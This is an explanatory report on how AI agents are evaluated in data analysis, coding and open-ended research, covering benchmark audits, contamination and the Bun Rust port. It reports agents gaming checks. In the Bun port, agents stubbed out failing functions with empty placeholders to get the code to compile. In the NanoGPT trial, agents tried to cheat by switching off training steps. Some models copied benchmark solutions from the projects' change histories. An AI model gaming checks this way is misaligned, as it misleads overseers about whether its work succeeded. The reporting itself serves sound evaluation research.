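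Agents can fail to notice that data needs repair, as they did with the contract data. In their main experiment, Ma and colleagues gave the agents notes on what was wrong with each dataset, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made about 54 tool calls per attempt as it worked through the garbled contract numbers. Without the notes, it made 39. The researchers report that agents without notes never discovered the corruption and returned wrong answers.

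Across all datasets, however, removing the notes changed the scores by at most four percentage points. The notes sometimes did harm. On one question about customer records, the agent found the right answer, then read a note about damaged keys that applied to other questions and switched to a wrong one. A lack of information about the data's flaws is therefore not the agents' main problem.

Li and colleagues' results point to a different bottleneck. Asking GPT-5 to reason for longer didn't improve its score on the surveys, but removing the tool for searching the manuals by keyword lowered it from 69% to 58%. GPT-5 also failed to answer 9% of the questions in the required format. About 76% of its properly formatted answers were correct.

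Sun and colleagues found that the largest share of failures came from the analysis stage, which includes validation, summaries and statistical calculations. Among individual skills, agents were weakest at aligning and merging data, making histograms, and cleaning text. Sun and colleagues also raised the limits and reran some of the tasks on which agents had run out of time or steps. Scores hardly improved, and longer time limits sometimes led agents to take worse approaches.

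Catching these errors takes less time than redoing the analysis, but it requires a reviewer who could have done the analysis themselves. To catch the ISBN mistake, the reviewer has to read the extraction pattern or compare a sample of extracted years with the original text. Catching the averaging mistake requires thinking through what the question means.

### Losing track in a long session

In Xu and colleagues' sessions, accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points from the first tenth of a session to the last tenth. Accuracy was highest for requests that set up something new, followed by those that revised a definition, those that made a temporary change, and those that returned to an earlier version.

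Much of this decline comes from mistakes that carry over from previous turns. The most common kind of error was what Xu and colleagues call a cascade error, in which the agent handled the current request correctly but relied on a wrong result from an earlier turn. Cascade errors, choosing the wrong version of the analysis, and forgetting earlier information together accounted for 52% (GPT-5.4) to 69% (Kimi K2.6) of failures. Forgetting was the least common of the three. The models could usually retrieve what the user had said, but they lost track of which definitions and results currently applied.

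An agent with an accuracy of 48% may be making new mistakes on far fewer than half of the requests, because one mistake can spoil many later answers. Suppose an agent makes a new mistake on only 5% of turns but never recovers from one. After *t* turns, the chance that everything is still right is 0.95*ᵗ*. Averaged over a session of 33 turns, that gives an accuracy of 47%, close to the best score in the test. This agent's accuracy would fall by about 70 points between the first and last tenth of the session. The real decline is smaller, and some later requests don't depend on earlier mistakes.

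If mistakes build up in this way, progress could be fast. Cutting the agent's rate of new mistakes from 5% to 1% per turn would raise its average accuracy from 47% to about 85%. The same arithmetic applies to any long task in which errors persist, which is one reason modest gains in reliability can let agents complete much longer tasks.

An agent could stop a cascade by checking its earlier work, but as the sessions went on, the agents took fewer steps per request, on average about four fewer by the end, and relied more on tables they had already built. To test whether a fresh start would help, Xu and colleagues deleted all the variables and intermediate results once during a session, so that the agent had to rebuild them from the conversation. Accuracy improved slightly in sessions that were going badly, but fell substantially in sessions that were going well, because the agent had lost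 correct work. A fresh start is therefore useful only to someone who already knows that the analysis has gone wrong.

### Repeatability

If an agent has a 70% chance of getting a task right and its runs are independent, the chance that five runs are all correct is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. But a user who runs the task five times and takes the majority answer will be right at least about 84% of the time. If the agent instead always fails the same 30% of tasks, its average score is still 70%, but a majority vote doesn't help.

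The Data Agent Benchmark helps distinguish questions an agent consistently fails from those it answers inconsistently, because each agent tried every question five times. GPT-5.5 was right on 57% of attempts. If it had had the same 57% chance on every question, it would have answered about 98.5% of them (1 − 0.43⁵) correctly at least once. It actually did so on 70%. It therefore failed roughly 30% of the questions on all five attempts, and was right on about 81% (57/70) of its attempts at the rest. Repeating a question can reveal some of the inconsistency in the second group, because the answers will disagree, but it can't produce a correct answer to the questions the model always fails.

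Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues (2026), in *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents*, studied repeatability in a less well-defined task. They simulated a supply chain in which some producers deliver poor-quality goods, but nothing in the data marks a delivery as bad. The agent has to trace goods from producers through a wholesaler to the shops, notice where customers stopped buying, and name the combinations of supplier and product responsible. The score is the number of combinations in both the agent's list and the true list, divided by the number in at least one of them. If four combinations are responsible and the agent names three of them plus one that isn't, it scores 3/5, or 0.6.

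The researchers tested 15 configurations, most of them the same few models at low or high reasoning effort. They ran each configuration five times under each of four conditions, for 300 runs in total. GPT-5.4 at its highest effort averaged 0.87, compared with 0.36 across all configurations.

The measure of consistency was the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort this was 0.12, so its scores typically varied by about 12% of their average. GPT-5.2 at its highest effort had the second-best average, 0.65, but its coefficient was 0.37. GPT-5.4 at low effort averaged only 0.37, with a coefficient of 0.70. More effort didn't always help, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher and more consistently at low effort.

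The problem was solvable, since several configurations got perfect scores in some runs. Łabędzki and colleagues conclude that most models don't reliably find a workable strategy, so they follow a productive line of reasoning in only some runs. A clearer prompt barely changed the average score, which was 0.39 compared with 0.41 for the original prompt. Weakening the signal in the data lowered the average to 0.23.

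The researchers also combine the two measures into *business utility* = mean × e^(−2.25 × CV^0.88), where CV is the coefficient of variation. A CV of 0.37 puts business utility about 60% below the mean. The constants 2.25 and 0.88 come from psychological research on how much people dislike losing money, and nobody has shown that they describe what an inconsistent analysis costs a company. The mean and the CV are more informative separately. Five runs per condition are also few for estimating variation, and all the runs concerned one kind of simulated business problem.

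Even so, the jump from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 suggests that consistency can improve quickly between models. GPT-6 Astra's consistent pass rate in Leban and colleagues' tests fits that trend, although their tasks included the question and this one left most of the exploration to the agent.

### Answer keys, harnesses and absent colleagues

Errors in a benchmark's answer key make its scores less reliable. Ma and colleagues cite an audit of two widely used benchmarks in which a model translates a question into a database query. The audit found errors in 52.8% of the items in one and 62.8% in the other. With that many errors, a ranking of the best models may mostly reflect which of them make the same mistakes as the key. Coding benchmarks have had similar problems. The newer benchmarks have been checked more carefully, but a coding agent converted most of the notebooks in LongDS into sessions, and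 reviewers discarded nine of the 77 because they couldn't resolve the problems. All of these benchmarks probably still contain some errors.

A weak harness can also make a model look less capable than it is. Sun and colleagues ran three models in four harnesses each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 46.7% in Smolagents, a general-purpose harness, but 31.6% in OpenAI's Codex, where it often stopped before producing a solution. Kimi K2.5 did best in Codex and worst in Smolagents. The top score, 48.8%, came from the harness with the lowest average over the three models, about 40%. File size mattered too, because Smolagents keeps data in memory between steps, while agents in the other harnesses often reloaded a gigabyte each time and ran out of time. A company that adapts its harness to its own data should be able to beat these scores.

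The scores also depend on how hard the designers chose to make the test. Ma and colleagues aimed for questions hard enough to separate the agents but not so hard that they would all fail. Xu and colleagues rewrote requests that were too easy and deleted reminders of earlier definitions, which a considerate user might have included. So an agent that scores 57% could get a much higher share of an ordinary company's questions right if the questions are simple and the data is well kept.

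In other respects the benchmarks are easier than real work. Every question needs a single stable answer, so Ma and colleagues left out questions like "why are my sales going down?", which managers often ask. Li and colleagues' questions don't require standard errors or confidence intervals, though a survey estimate is hard to use without them. LongDS only partly covers open-ended exploration and charts. These tasks mostly require judgment, and good scores on other tasks provide little evidence of how well models do them.

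The agent also has no one to ask in these tests, so it has to guess when it is unsure. A new employee who isn't sure which ratings to average, or why two systems disagree about a contract number, would ask a colleague who has seen the problem before. Letting the agent ask would probably raise its scores, but only if it noticed problems such as the garbled contract numbers.

Companies have deployed data analysis systems without waiting for better benchmark scores. Ma and colleagues report that Uber's system for querying data in plain language handles over 1.2 million queries a month, and that thousands of OpenAI employees use an internal data agent that covers 70,000 datasets. These figures show that people find such systems useful, but they don't measure how many answers are wrong or how often anyone notices the errors.

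## Benchmarks of code generation and their audits

A bug can have many correct fixes, so a script can't score them all by comparing text with an answer key, as it can for data questions, which usually have one right answer. Designers of coding benchmarks instead run the repaired program and test how it behaves. This makes the repair a verifiable task, but the scores are only as reliable as the tests. In 2026 OpenAI audited the two best-known benchmarks of this kind and found so many bad tests that it stopped recommending either.

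### How a repository benchmark works

A repository holds a software project's code and a record of every past change to it. When users of an open-source project find a bug or want a new feature, they describe it in an issue. A developer then proposes a change to the code in a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official version. Many pull requests also add tests, short programs that run the code on a chosen input and check the result.

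*SWE-bench* (2023) turned these records into an exam of 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects. One problem comes from SymPy, a library for algebra. A user had reported that a function for solving equations in remainder arithmetic sometimes missed the root *x* = 0. An agent takes the exam as follows:

1. The designers restore the repository to its state just before a developer fixed the issue.
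2. The agent receives the code and the text of the issue, but not the developer's fix or the tests.
3. The agent edits the code.
4. A script runs two groups of hidden tests on the result. The first group failed before the developer's fix and passed after it. The second passed both before and after, so a failure there means the agent has broken something else.
5. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

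In October 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems in SWE-bench. Some of the unsolved problems were unfair, because the issue was ambiguous or the tests were too specific. To remove these, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and in August 2024 it published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the top score on that set was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The two scores come from different sets of problems, but removing unfair problems can't explain a fortyfold rise.

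### Correct fixes that fail the tests

By then progress had slowed, with the top score rising only six points in six months. To find out whether the models or the tests were responsible, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers examine each of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that accept only one particular way of writing the fix. In one case, the developer happened to name a new function get_annotation, and the hidden tests load it by that name, which the issue doesn't mention. An agent that solves the problem with a function called anything else fails before the tests check what its code does.

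In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior the issue didn't describe. The missing root in SymPy is one example. The developer's pull request fixed three issues, and the benchmark gives the agent only one of them but keeps the tests for all three. Models often fixed the reported fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3, and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. If none of those 82 can be solved fairly, and all the problems that OpenAI didn't audit are sound, the highest fair score is about 84%. The leading models were already close to that, so the slowdown in their scores is weak evidence about whether their programming was still improving.

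### Models that have seen the answers

Exposure to a benchmark's answers during training, which researchers usually call contamination, raises scores. The projects in SWE-bench are public, and developers train models on public code, so a model's training data may include the fixes it is tested on.

OpenAI first noticed that models had memorized benchmark problems when GPT-5.2 solved 31 that its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter with that name. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns per problem to test what they had memorized. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the issue's details and the exact code change. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's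 comment word for word. All the models tested had memorized at least some of the problems.

These probes show that the models had seen some answers, but not how many points this added to any model's score. Exposure matters most on the flawed problems. A model that remembers the name get_annotation passes that test, while an equally capable model that has never seen the name fails it. A higher score near the top of the scale can therefore reflect better memory of the projects.

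OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark by the data company Scale AI. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes its public part, which has 731 tasks in four programming languages. The top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew its advice. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). An earlier audit by a single programmer, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, had estimated that 15–24% of tasks were unsolvable.

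If 34.1% of the tasks are broken, only 65.9% are sound, yet the best model passed 80.3%, so at least 14 percentage points of its score must come from broken tasks. Some of them can come from tasks whose tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix passes, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. The remaining five points or so must come from tasks where the tests were too strict or the instructions were incomplete or misleading. The model may have guessed what those tests required, or it may have already known. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied the solutions from the projects' own change histories.

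The same figures also give a minimum for the improvement. At the start of the eight months, models passed about 170 tasks. Even if all of those were sound, that was at most 35% of the 482 sound tasks. At the end, the best model passed about 587. Even if those included all 249 broken tasks, it passed about 338 sound ones, or 70%. The pass rate on sound tasks therefore at least roughly doubled, so broken tasks alone can't account for the rise. This calculation doesn't correct for training exposure or copying, which could have inflated the final figure on sound tasks too.

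### Newer suites

Terminal-Bench tests a broader kind of work. The agent operates a computer through typed commands, and a script checks the result, such as a repaired database, a trained model or a mathematical proof. In May 2026 the designers repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Most scores then rose, by as much as 12.1% for one agent (Terminal-Bench, 2026), because flaws in the tasks had lowered them. By October the best models scored above 87% in runs by the evaluation company Vals AI, which has since stopped using the test.

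The designers collected 74 harder tasks for version 3.0. Claude Fable 5 scored 33.8% on these tasks, compared with 83.8% on version 2.1. Both scores come from the same model, so neither alone measures how much programming it can do.

Version 4.0 mainly fixes problems in the benchmark. The designers removed eight tasks, fixed 19, and raised the time limit to eight hours for every task because some agents had been failing only because they ran out of time. Snorkel AI, a company that supports the project, counts 66 remaining tasks. The Terminal-Bench team reports "still lots of room to improve" on the new version. The team runs the leaderboard tests itself, with grants from funders including OpenAI, Anthropic and other model developers. It marks the benchmark's files with a distinctive string of characters so that developers can filter them out of training data. Agents have internet access during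 the test but are told not to look for solutions.

A benchmark by researchers from Alibaba and several Asian universities comes closest to ordinary requests. According to Arab 48's Arabic news report *رغم تقدمها* (2026), they started from 26,314 real coding sessions and looked for moments when the agent had visibly failed the user, for instance when the user had to rephrase a request repeatedly or undo the agent's edits by hand. They turned these into 273 tasks with 2,331 hidden acceptance criteria, an average of between eight and nine per task. Checkers opened each edited application in a browser and also reviewed the code, so that a button that looked right but did nothing would not count.

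| Suite | Tasks | Who ran the tests | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | Vals AI | 87.6% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 74 | Terminal-Bench | 34.4% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 | Terminal-Bench-Science | 30.0% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Tasks from difficult user sessions | 273 | Alibaba and universities | 26.4% (GPT-6 Astra) |

Terminal-Bench-Science, a sister project led from Stanford, uses workflows that scientists contributed from their own research. The runs of version 3.0 and the science suite did not include Astra or Opus 5.5, so those two rows probably understate what the best current models can do.

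The Alibaba result is from November 2026 and includes Astra. Astra met an average of 69.9% of a task's criteria, but met all of them in only 26.4% of tasks. If it had missed criteria at random, it would have completed about 5% of the tasks (0.699 to the power of 8.5), so its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. It completed 41% of the tasks that involved a local edit based on an image, recording or document, but only 17.9% of those that needed coordinated changes across a whole repository. An ordinary user should see a higher success rate, because the researchers chose requests that had already given agents trouble.

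In a small test, the technology site VentureBeat planted five kinds of fault in a program of about 8,400 lines that its staff use, and gave four models three attempts to repair each. According to Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI*, all four models repaired the simplest fault every time, because its cause and symptom were in the same part of the code. None repaired the hardest, in which two faults hid each other's symptoms. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 10 of 15 attempts for about $89, and Opus 5.5 in 9 of 15 for $29. These are too few attempts to show which of the two is more skilled.

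### Whether maintainers would accept the code

A change can pass every test and still be one that no maintainer wants. It may fix the symptom in the wrong place, duplicate existing code, or ignore the project's conventions, and each of these makes later changes harder.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 issues. Of these changes, 265 had passed the hidden tests. The changes came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the newest models were about a year old by late 2026. The maintainers weren't told who had written a change, and they accepted it or asked for revisions as they would in their normal work.

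Maintainers also disagree with one another, and the same person may be stricter on some days than on others. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human changes, all of which the projects had merged, and the reviewers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% is adjusted to 50%.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test score, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Many rejections concerned code quality, such as verbose code or disregard for the project's standards. In others, the reviewer found that the change broke something elsewhere or hadn't fixed the issue, which means the tests had passed an incorrect change.

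METR warns against reading this result as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a pull request after the first review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The changes were also small, since the original fixes averaged about 17 lines. The study measures how much work remains for a person after an agent reports success, which for those models was often another round of revision.

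It's less clear whether the gap is closing. Acceptance rose about 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. When METR kept only the models that had been the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Someone who extrapolates from SWE-bench scores should therefore adjust the scores downward, but the study gives little reason to assume slower growth.

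METR also had the maintainers review 31 changes, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. They found a wrongly rejected fix for only one issue. OpenAI's figure of 59.4% is much higher, but OpenAI had picked problems that a strong model kept failing. METR's sample is also small, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to 19%.

METR's study measures maintainability better than the other qualities that tests miss. The models' improvement in maintainability was uneven. Most of the gain from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, while GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models despite passing about as many tests.

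Security is harder to judge from such results, because METR's reviewers had no separate category for it and security flaws are often invisible in normal use. Suppose an agent writes a search page that pastes whatever the visitor types into a database command. The page works for every ordinary search and passes every test built from such searches, but an attacker can type a command that deletes the database. Only a test or a reviewer that looks for the attack will find the flaw. An agent's pass rate on a benchmark like SWE-bench is therefore almost no evidence of how secure its code is.

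### The Bun port

In contrast to these results, agents rewrote a large working program in one case, and the new version went into use. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and people download it over 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner and many Claude agents translated it from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust, in 11 days in May 2026. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments.

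Memory errors prompted the move. In Zig, programmers have to write the instructions that release memory a program no longer needs. If they forget one, the program slowly fills the computer's memory. If the program releases the same memory twice, or uses it after releasing it, it can crash, and attackers can sometimes exploit the error. The Rust compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects most such mistakes before the program runs.

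Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. Agents then recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, they translated all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version and two others looked for mistakes. The reviewers saw only the new code, without the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Another agent applied the corrections. Up to 64 agents worked at once.

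According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first translation took about two days, and none of it worked. The compiler listed about 16,000 errors. The agents divided up the errors, and once the program compiled, they turned to the failing tests. On 14 May the full test suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner merged the new version. The computing cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year, and says he would never have assigned them to it.

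Few projects suit agents this well, because the work could be checked at almost every step. Bun's tests are written in a third language, TypeScript, and run the program from outside, so the team could apply the same tests to the old and new versions. The suite had about 60,000 tests, with as many as 1.39 million separate checks. The old program also defined exactly what the new one should do, so an agent translating a file could look at the original, whereas an agent in SWE-bench has to guess what a user meant. The compiler caught many of the most dangerous mistakes.

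The agents still needed supervision. Early on, they ran commands that wiped out one another's work. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, some removed the errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty placeholders. He responded by changing the reviewers' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Before merging, he also checked that the tests were running and that the agents hadn't set any to be skipped.

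By July, users and staff had found 19 new bugs introduced by the port, all of which the team has fixed. One came from a line that performs a step and checks the result. The line looks nearly the same in Zig and Rust, but Zig runs it in every version of the program, while Rust removes it from the version that users receive, so that version skipped the step. Another came from a placeholder value that an agent never replaced, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, fewer than some real projects needed. More than a million checks had failed to detect either bug. Nineteen bugs in half a million lines is still a low rate, though it counts only bugs noticed within two months.

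Sumner has a stake in the story he reports. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a version of Claude Fable 5 that the company hadn't yet released. But outsiders can check parts of his account. Willison examined the copy of Claude Code on his computer and found evidence that it runs on the Rust version of Bun, as Sumner had written. The software company Prisma launched a public service on the Rust version and reported that it handled failures the old version could not.

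The port is good evidence that errors need not accumulate over a long job. In the long data-analysis sessions described earlier, one unnoticed mistake could spoil everything that came after it. Here, agents made thousands of mistakes and the job still succeeded, because the compiler, the reviewing agents and the tests caught most of them soon after they appeared. These checks also made it feasible for Sumner to supervise the work. The new version added over a million lines, and he would have had to read about 92,000 a day to cover them all in 11 days. Instead, he read samples, compared them with the Zig originals and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies.

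Other ports of existing software may go equally well. Anthropic reports that individual developers there migrated ten code packages, each with tens to hundreds of thousands of lines, in a month. But most new software has no older version to copy and no finished test suite, so someone has to decide what the program should do and write tests that accept every correct version and reject the wrong ones. To make SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three engineers check every problem's requirements and tests, and about a sixth of the problems they kept still turned out to be flawed.

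## Trials of open-ended research

In the Bun port, the old program defined what the new one should do, and the tests measured how much work was left. A research project usually starts with neither, so someone has to choose the question, notice when a result is wrong, and decide when to stop.

Suppose a researcher thinks a certain kind of training makes language models more honest, but the first experiment shows no effect. The idea may be wrong, the code may have a bug, or the experiment may have been too small to detect the effect. The researcher has to decide whether to drop the idea, check the code or run a larger experiment, with no error message to show which is right. An agent that can do all three perfectly will still fail if it keeps choosing the wrong one.

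Reproducing a published study tests less than this, because the original researchers have already chosen the question and their result provides a target to match. In 2025 the Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who recheck published social science, compared teams working without AI, teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant, and teams that let it lead. The unassisted and assisted teams reproduced results about equally often, and both did much better than the AI-led teams. The unassisted teams also found more major errors in the original studies than either of the other groups. The models dated from 2024, and an agent has since replicated the voting study in under an hour, so AI-led teams would probably do better now.

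### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on whole projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave an agent the central question of a paper that wasn't yet public, then asked the people who wrote that paper to grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

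Developers had previously submitted AI-written papers to ordinary peer review, and a few were accepted. These acceptances are weak evidence because peer review is noisy. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper had a 5% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted.

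Both papers in the shadow evaluation were NeurIPS submissions. One was about the personas language models take on and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is getting data unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. It had $3,000 for running costs, a separate allowance for experiments, and access to the open web. It could send drafts to a second agent and three outside AI tools for review.

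The agents handled all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing, an agent traced the fault to a missing directory and fixed it. People stepped in only to patch a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had predicted how this part would go expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

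The authors still rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got a 2 and the other a 1. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, called the experiments "bizarre" and thought the agent had hand-picked the traits it studied. Viet Nguyen objected that the other agent had tried a few signals from inside the model that didn't work and concluded that no such signal could work. Both reviewers found the writing very hard to follow. Both papers also exceeded the page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

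The agents started with hypotheses that both reviewers said resembled their own early ones, but they tested them poorly. The persona agent planned to compare three methods over about 40 hours, but stopped after five hours because the first method looked promising. The other agent abandoned one hypothesis after another because of small experiments and settled on a negative result 40 hours early.

When experiments are small, this habit can lead agents to abandon ideas that work. If three ideas all work, but each quick test has only 30% power, an agent that drops every idea after one failed test will drop all three about 34% of the time. The agents also started with their most ambitious ideas, so they dropped those first. Neither agent spent even half of its $3,000.

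The agents were better at noticing wrong results. In the study of tables, a replication on another model seemed to reverse the main finding, until the agent checked the statistics and found an error. The agent in the persona study ran a comparison that overturned its main claim. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results.

The agents were much worse at deciding what to do after a bad result. The reviewing agent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. It pointed out, for instance, that the failure of six hand-designed statistics didn't show that every other statistic would fail. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of doing the better study they needed. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool. An AI reviewer that can recognise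 bad research could in principle help train better research agents, but Kirgis and colleagues note that a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate here.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped write the study, regard AI as a normal technology, but they published the reviews and much of the underlying material so that others can judge. The scores of 1 and 2 are low enough that a modest bias wouldn't change the verdict. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness reproduced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of harness probably doesn't explain them.

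A bigger reservation is that the study didn't include the newer models GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5. The standard was also high, since NeurIPS rejects most human submissions too. An agent can be useful to a researcher long before it can write an acceptable paper alone.

### What a dollar buys on the NanoGPT speedrun

A verdict of "reject" gives little idea of how close an agent came. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a more gradual measure that METR has proposed, called the expenditure horizon. It is the amount of spending at which an agent and human experts would achieve the same improvement on a task. With smaller budgets, the agent would achieve more than the experts, while larger budgets favour the experts. Spending includes human labour, computing for experiments and running the agent, all measured in dollars.

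METR's trial used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers train a small language model as fast as possible on standardised hardware. Since May 2024 they have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 documented steps. To estimate the effort involved, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 assess each step. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work per 1% speed-up, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of the contributors' time had gone into ideas that didn't work.

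The agents started from the March 2026 record and could spend up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The resulting expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

The top figure must belong to Opus 4.8, because at $2,500 per 1%, people would gain about 1.3% for $3,300, and no other agent gained that much in total. Opus 4.8 must also have made most of its progress by the time it had spent $3,300. If it went on to spend the full $10,000, it gained only about 0.2 percentage points from the last $6,700, while people would have gained about 2.7% for the same money.

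METR stresses that the cost of human work is very uncertain, and the horizon depends heavily on it. If people need $5,000 for each 1%, the horizon for Opus 4.8 rises to between $6,600 and $7,500. That is still at most 3% of the $250,000 that METR estimates for all the human work on the speedrun.

The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though most were adjustments to existing settings. His favourite was a low-level optimisation from GPT-5.5. The agents also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before it finished.

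The trial left out Opus 5 and other models that were already available when The Decoder wrote about it. It also measured agents working alone, while most researchers use them as tools. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which people worked with AI. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group got in eight, a 1.8x speed-up. Since everyone in this comparison used AI, the speed-up measures Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.6 on this task, not how much either model helps compared with working unaided.

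### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

Speedruns are verifiable tasks, because anyone can time the training. METR's update to its capability tests, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), covers the time-horizon measurements for which METR is best known and also judgment tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's report on two of these tasks.

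In one trial, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR researchers then scored. Designing an evaluation involves many of the same decisions as a research project. The designer must decide what is worth measuring, find tasks of the right difficulty, and anticipate how a model might get a high score without having the ability in question. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

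The same article reports that Opus 5.5 and other newer models are now what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The models have improved at designing evaluations within a year, but METR's researchers still wouldn't use the results. Both can be true if the bar is lower than usefulness to METR's own researchers, but the article doesn't define the bar.

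In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR evidently considers this kind of reasoning relevant to AI research, since its pre-release tests of Opus 5.5 also included a dataset of rated conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). No experiment can settle how good a philosophical argument is, so part of the gap may reflect disagreement with the human raters rather than poor judgment.

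Scores like these are hard to turn into a trend. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" doesn't give a doubling time, and nobody knows how much better a model must get before its designs are worth using. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Ten alignment failures

The best case for automated research comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study with close ties to Anthropic. An alignment failure is a behaviour that a model's developers don't want, such as deception, inventing facts, or sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Chen and colleagues picked ten such failures and had agents look for training methods that reduce them in small, openly available models. The procedure for each failure was as follows:

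1. Four agents survey the published research.
2. Each of five agents, all running on Opus 4.8, reads the survey and a shared leaderboard and chooses a method to try.
3. The agent writes a short paper describing the method before it sees any results. A monitoring agent checks that the paper matches the code and that the method doesn't use benchmark data or copy a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
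5. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the result goes on the leaderboard.

The agents repeat steps 2 to 5 for up to 48 hours. The score on each benchmark is the share of the gap to perfection that the training has closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that starts at 0.60 and reaches 0.80 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of these shares across the benchmarks, so a method scores zero if even one benchmark shows no improvement. Methods that clearly harm the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions are disqualified, whatever their score.

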